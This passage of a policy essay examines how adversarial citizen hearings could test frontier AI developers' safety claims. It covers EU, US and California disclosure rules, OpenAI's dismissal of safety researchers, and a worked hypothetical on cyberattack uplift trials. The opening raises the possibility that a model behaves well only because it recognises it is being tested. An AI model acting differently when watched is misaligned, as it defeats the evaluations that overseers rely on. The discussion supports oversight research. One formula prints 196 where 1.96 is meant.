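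Even full access might not let an opposing expert check the claim about Opus 4.6 and misalignment. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, running the same test more often adds little. Researchers would need a way to tell whether the model also behaves well when it does not think it is being observed, and they do not agree on one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the field more generally lacks a stable scientific consensus. They separate problems that experts don't yet know how to solve from those with known solutions that companies have not put into practice.

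That distinction would help a panel. A challenger can fairly blame a company for skipping a test that its competitors run. If no adequate test exists, the challenger can show only that the company is too confident, not that the model is dangerous. The panel then has to decide whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure, and more cross-examination won't settle that question.

### Who receives the evidence under the current rules

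In the European Union, evidence about a model goes to officials. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

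The Commission could use these powers to obtain the records that an opposing expert lacks. But the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and gives critics no right to a copy. An expert appointed by the Commission would see the evidence as its investigator, but would not be free to use it against the company before a citizen panel.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, relies on auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor reports first to the company that hired it, so an opposing expert may learn only that the audit took place unless its terms require publication.

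The audits could also establish only a limited amount for now. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could auditors rule out deception by the company about something important, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from a growing market for audits, but admitting what auditors can't yet do hardly serves their interests.

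Under the plan, the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. This would protect legitimate secrets, but a challenger would have the auditor's conclusions without much of the evidence needed to dispute them.

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would check developers. Licensing could make a verifier less dependent on the developer's goodwill, since the developer could not replace it with a friendly but unqualified one. But the evidence would still go to the verifier, and an opposing expert would receive it only if the law also gave opponents access to the verifier's files or required the verifier to answer their questions.

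California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A challenger can quote these documents and compare them with what the company does. But the company only has to summarize its risk assessments, and it may remove trade secrets or anything that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

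The more sensitive reports go to the state. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an opposing expert can't get them through a records request.

The California law also protects employees who work on these risks. Their company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to fix it. This protection does not cover telling an outside evaluator or an opposing expert.

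### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees could tell a challenger which tests went badly and which documents to ask for. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information it meant.

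The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak recalls being told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers feared that the dismissals had made their colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

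The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can tell an evaluator something important for safety and break a confidentiality rule in the same message. Without seeing the messages and the policy, an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used one as an excuse.

Whoever is right, other employees have a reason to be careful. A researcher who is unsure whether a rule covers a document will now probably leave it out of an email to METR. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company could reduce this effect by publishing the rule and explaining what staff may tell an evaluator. A government that convened a citizen panel could go further and require, as a condition of the hearing, that employees who answer a challenger's questions be protected.

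An employee's evidence would need checking like anyone else's, since an employee who has just lost their job may be angry and a current one may hold shares in the company. Insiders are most useful for naming documents, because a panel can then judge a document without deciding whether to trust the insider.

### Company documents before juries

Courts have recently shown that lay people can see a technology company's internal safety research. A trial against Meta and Google's YouTube opened in Los Angeles on 9 February 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman, said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents and questioned the company's executives about Project MYST, research that found parental supervision had little to do with whether teenagers used social media compulsively.

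On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded the woman a total of $6 million. The companies denied responsibility and said they would appeal. The verdict shows that twelve people without special training could work through a large technology company's records, with experts on both sides disputing what the records meant. It doesn't prove that the jurors understood the research correctly, and they also heard much other evidence about the woman's life.

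The jurors saw those documents because the companies had to hand them over before the trial. But the trial came years after the woman had started using the products, and a panel on a frontier model would need such documents before the model's release.

An opposing expert can sometimes recover evidence that a company says it doesn't have, as happened in a case against Tesla. In 2019 a car using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, killed a young woman in Florida. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash. An expert working for the victims then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

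The expert could look for the missing data because the computer had survived the crash and he was allowed to examine it. The transcripts of a frontier model's safety tests are on servers belonging to the developer or to a company it pays.

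## How an adversarial citizen hearing on a frontier model would work

Several campaigners want citizens to help govern AI. Their plans deal mostly with who should sit on a panel and how its members should talk to each other, and much less with who should test the evidence the panel hears.

### What campaigners have proposed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to the company's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, replied that such promises were not enough. They argue that companies and countries would slow down together if each could trust the others to do it, which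 requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators brought in by the laboratories, using the laboratories' own risk limits, can't reassure a rival government. They therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

That independence would stop a company from choosing the citizens or the question, but not from controlling the evidence.

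Landemore had published a more detailed plan in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has three stages:

- AI chatbots ask people around the world what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and produce a draft statement within months.
- People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies meet, and a global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the text.

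The first stage would run on the AI companies' own platforms, because nobody else can reach hundreds of millions of people in the same week. Landemore warns that having a single model write the draft would leave "no independent adversarial record" to check it against. The plan therefore has several models discuss the draft and adds human deliberation later, but it gives no role to opposing experts. Such experts may not be needed for a question about what AI is for, but citizens would need them to judge a company's safety test.

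Taiwan has already held assemblies on AI. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes. Tang says the government then chose a statistically representative sample of 447 people. They met online in groups of ten. An AI system showed transcripts, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Tang says a proposal went forward only if everyone in the group could live with it.

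Tang's descriptions of these tables mention no opposing advocates. The rule of consent suits a choice between policies because it filters out drastic ideas, but it is a poor way to establish facts. One confused person can block a correct finding, and ten people can agree on a wrong one. Tang says that Taiwan's assemblies now draw on people harmed by each category of AI system, which gives them another source of evidence that companies don't control. A panel that met before a model's release would have no such people to ask.

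The third proposal is the Citizens' Track, a campaign to make public deliberation part of international AI governance. Its white paper came out on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies and colleagues (2026) propose community assemblies in many countries and "docking points" through which international negotiators would have to consider the results. In their summary, they ask organisers to create and share "high-quality evidence and resources" but do not mention opposing advocates. The organisers could still add them, because in September the Citizens' Track was holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. A shared briefing is much cheaper than sending two experts to every meeting, but a mistake in it would reach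 every assembly.

Smaller proposals come closer to reviewing safety evidence. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed five options, one of which was for citizens to comment on scientific reports before international summits. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests running several citizens' juries in parallel, including one on safety, with a public record of every hearing.

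The clearest proposal for a funded challenger comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). It recommends that outside experts write a "risk case" against a safety case, because reviewers may not notice when a safety case omits an important danger. This would in effect put the AI system "on trial". The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person. Regulators could pay the challengers, so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case. A regulator or an industry committee, rather than a panel of citizens, would then decide.

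It is hard to find a proposal for a full science court on AI, in which scientists would rule on disputed safety facts. An article in Lawfare recommends courts inside AI companies, but these would interpret the ambiguous rules that models have to follow.

### Finding an opponent

This example, with invented figures, shows what could happen if organisers put a paid challenger before a citizen panel. A developer claims that its new model "does not materially help novices carry out cyberattacks". The developer gave 80 beginners eight hours each to break into a practice network. Six of the 40 who could use the model succeeded, as did four of the 40 who worked without it. The government has made a licence depend on the hearing, so the developer will attend.

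The organisers first need somebody to argue the other side. Prominent people debate AI in public, as the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball did when they argued about banning superintelligence on the programme Doom Debates. Reading the logs of one trial is duller and requires a security engineer and a statistician. Experts can also be expensive. When Elon Musk's lawyers called the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert witness, he charged $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek. At that rate, 100 hours of preparation would cost $500,000, though less famous experts would charge much less.

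The organisers also have to decide how to pay the challenger. A firm has a reason to go easy on the developer if it hopes to win testing contracts from it, and a reason to exaggerate if it earns a bonus for every rejected claim. A fixed fee and a two-year ban on working for the developer would reduce both problems. But a fixed fee removes the reward for searching hard, which was the main advantage of advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. The organisers could partly replace that reward by publishing the challenger's work, so that a lazy search would damage its reputation.

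If no competent opponent applies, the organisers should say so and postpone the hearing, because a weak challenger who found nothing could give the panel false confidence.

### Taking "materially" out of the claim

The referee now has to get the claim into a form that evidence could contradict, as Mazur did with the dispute over power lines. "Materially" is the main difficulty, because it combines a measurement with an opinion about how much help is too much. After some argument, the two sides accept this version:

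*Beginners who use the model for eight hours break into the practice network at most five percentage points more often than similar beginners who have only the internet.*

The five-point limit is a choice about risk, so neither the referee nor the developer should set it. The panel could set it before hearing the results, or use one set by an earlier panel.

The likely failure at this step is a new claim that is precise but too narrow. A model might help little on one practice network but help a criminal a great deal in writing a convincing fraudulent email. The referee should therefore keep the developer's original sentence in front of the panel, with a list of everything it covers that the trial did not test.

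### What the two statisticians agree on

Six successes in 40 is 15 per cent and four in 40 is 10 per cent, so the model's users did better by five points. The approximate 95 per cent interval around that difference, in percentage points, is

5 ± 196 × √(0.15 × 0.85/40 + 0.10 × 0.90/40) = 5 ± 14.5,

or roughly −10 to +20. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true difference. The data therefore fit a model that does not help at all, or even gets in the way, and also one that triples the success rate.

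Both statisticians would do much the same calculation, so they can sign a statement agreeing that the trial cannot rule out a large effect. They can also agree that this is because the trial was too small. If the model really doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. The developer would have needed around 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect.

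The referee has to word the agreed fact carefully. "The difference was not statistically significant" is true, but many panellists would take it to mean there was no difference. The referee could try the sentence on a few people outside the hearing and ask what they think it means.

The sides still dispute whether eight hours was long enough. The developer's expert thinks most beginners got stuck on problems that no chatbot would solve. The challenger replies that a real attacker has weeks, and that the model's users might have increased their lead with more time.

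### Asking for the trials nobody reported

The challenger next asks for a list of every similar trial that the developer ran, including any it stopped early. A single reported trial is weaker evidence if the developer could choose it from several. Suppose the model really raises the success rate from 10 to 25 per cent. One trial of 80 people would show a difference of five points or less about 15 per cent of the time. If the developer ran three such trials and reported only the smallest difference, that difference would be five points or less about 38 per cent of the time.

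In this example the list reveals one earlier trial:

| Trial | Succeeded with the model | Succeeded without it | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 6 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 5 points | −10 to +20 |
| Unreported | 9 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 15 points | 0 to +30 |
| Both together | 15 of 80 | 7 of 80 | 10 points | −1 to +21 |

Adding the second trial doubles the best estimate, though the combined data still do not prove that the model helps. The developer may have had a good reason for leaving that trial out, such as a fault in the practice network. The challenger should then ask whether the developer decided to discard the trial before or after seeing the result, and request the message recording that decision.

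Secrecy is the obvious danger at this step. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, write that the material needed to check such claims is "routinely withheld". They want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to set reproducibility standards for these claims. A conference can reject a paper, but it cannot make a company hand over a trial that the company never wrote up. If the developer refused the request, the organisers of a hearing could treat the claim as unproved. A false answer would be harder to deal with, because the panel could not check a developer's statement that no other trials existed unless evaluators with the access Amodei and Altman promised were free to look and report what they found.

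### Questions from the challenger and the panel

Cross-examination works best on answers that a witness can't improvise. When the host of Doom Debates asked Ball to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, Ball said 0.01 per cent. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball later wrote that he had made up the figure on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously. The referee should therefore require witnesses to submit every number in writing beforehand, and reserve live questioning for how they arrived at those numbers.

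The challenger has read the trial's logs and asks the developer's expert how many beginners got halfway, by taking control of the first computer on the network. The expert answers that 21 of the 40 model users did, compared with 10 of the others. The gap of 27.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 7 to 48, is unlikely to be due to chance. This result supports the challenger's argument about time, since people who are halfway after eight hours may finish after 20.

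The developer's expert must then have a chance to reply, and can fairly object that the challenger chose that measure after seeing the logs and may have tried many others that showed nothing. The referee could ask the challenger for a list of all the measures tried. Mock jurors often miss flaws of this kind, so both experts should explain the problem step by step on a screen rather than just name it.

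The logs also contain working instructions for breaking into computers, which nobody should read out in public. The panel needs the counts more than the exact commands, so both experts could read the logs in a secure room and agree on plain descriptions, such as "the model corrected a faulty program, and the participant then got in". A security specialist who works for neither side could decide what was too dangerous to publish, because a developer would be tempted to label embarrassing material as hazardous. If the experts disagree about what a log shows, though, the panel will have to trust one of them without seeing the log.

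Panellists may ask questions that neither side planned for. The Arizona jurors often checked a witness's claim against another source, and a panellist here might ask whether "only the internet" included other companies' chatbots. If it did, the trial measured what this model adds to the chatbots already on sale. Otherwise, it compared the model with a world without chatbots, which is a better guide to how much AI has helped attackers in total. The developer's expert may not know the answer, so the hearing should include a gap of a week or two before a second session, even though the developer will complain about the delay.

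### What the panel can find

The panel can now rule on the reworded claim with one of three findings: the model adds at most five points, it adds more than five, or the evidence does not settle the matter. Together, the two trials are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of 21 points, so the third finding is the right one.

With that finding, the licence is delayed if the developer has the burden of proof and granted if the government has it. The organisers should announce which rule applies before the hearing, because Block and Parker's results suggest that the panellists may otherwise choose a halfway measure.

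The finding will also go out of date quickly, because an update could make the model better at hacking a few months later. Nobody could hold a full hearing for every update. Instead, a finding could expire once the model's score on an agreed hacking test rose by a stated amount. The developer would probably run that test, so the panel would again depend on the company, but only for a single score that an outsider with access to the model could check by repeating the test.

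### How much added risk to accept

Suppose 2,000 beginners a year would seriously attempt an attack, and that they would succeed about as often as the people in the trial. A rise of five percentage points in the success rate would then mean 100 more successful attacks a year, and a rise of 20 points would mean 400. People who agree on every fact about the trial could still disagree about whether 100 more attacks are acceptable. Someone whose hospital lost its records in an attack may think that is too many, while a shopkeeper who uses the same model to protect a website may accept them.

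Companies now answer this question for themselves. Altman has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and argues that most people would refuse the trade if they had a say. Austin cites a poll that found 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. The poll suggests a wish for caution, but it does not show how many extra attacks people would tolerate or what they would want in return. A panel could consider both.

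The panel could set the acceptable limit before anyone has a model to release. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could meet in advance to set the limits within which officials may act in an emergency. The same approach would help with fast releases. One panel could spend several weekends on the limit, and panels at later hearings would only have to decide whether a particular model stayed within it.

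A limit set in advance would also let developers work out how much evidence to collect. To rule out an increase of more than five percentage points, a trial would need about 280 people in each group, even if both groups did equally well and only 10 per cent of each succeeded. A developer that knew this would not have stopped at 40. But a fixed limit covers only the danger its authors had in mind. For example, a limit on help for beginners would not restrict a model that helps experts or carries out attacks by itself.

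### An experiment to test the format

An experiment could compare panels with and without opposing advocates, a comparison the Oregon and South Korean panels lacked. The panels would review a safety dossier with known flaws.

The researchers would write a dossier making 12 safety claims about an imaginary model. In most versions, six claims would be sound and six flawed. The flawed claims would differ between versions, so that each claim was sound for some panels and flawed for others. Panellists could find some flaws, such as a test with no comparison group, by reading the dossier carefully. Others, such as an unreported trial, would show up only in the files behind it. A few versions should have no flaws, so that an expert could not assume there was something to find.

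Panels of 12 randomly selected people would then be randomly assigned to one of three treatments. Some would hear a presenter from the "developer", who would earn a bonus for each claim the panel accepted. Others would hear a neutral expert, and the rest would watch the developer's presenter and a challenger question each other. Every panel would have the same amount of time.

The neutral expert and the challenger would need equal pay, preparation time and access to the files. If only the challengers saw the files, cross-examination would get credit in the experiment for exposing flaws that anyone with the files could have found. Half of the neutral experts and half of the challengers should therefore get the files, while the others work from the dossier alone. That makes five groups of panels.

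Each panel would mark every claim as supported or unsupported. If the score counted only the flaws found, a panel could do well by rejecting every claim. Suppose a typical panel that watched a hearing found five of the six flaws but also rejected four of the six sound claims, while a typical panel with a neutral expert found three flaws and rejected one sound claim. The first panel made five mistakes and the second made four, but the hearing would still be the better choice if missing a flaw was more than one and a half times as bad as rejecting a sound claim. The researchers should set that weighting before they see any results.

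The experiment would need many panels because panel members influence each other, so each panel counts as one result. If panels' scores for finding flaws had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, 20 panels in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent. That would take 1,200 people across the five groups. Detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent would take about 80 panels in each group.

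Larger panels would be a poor substitute for opposing experts. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) studied a model in which a panel picks a location and everybody wants it close to them. They proved that a fairly small random panel is very unlikely to choose badly for the whole population, because its members' differences tend to balance out. Mistakes about evidence don't balance out if everyone has heard the same misleading briefing, so a panel of 100 could be as wrong as a panel of 12.

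The experiment would be partly artificial, because the researchers could plant only flaws they had thought of and no real company would be fighting to keep its files closed. But it would separate the value of opposing argument from the value of access to the files. If panels did as well with a neutral expert as with a challenger when both had the files, organisers could drop the second advocate and spend the money on getting the files.
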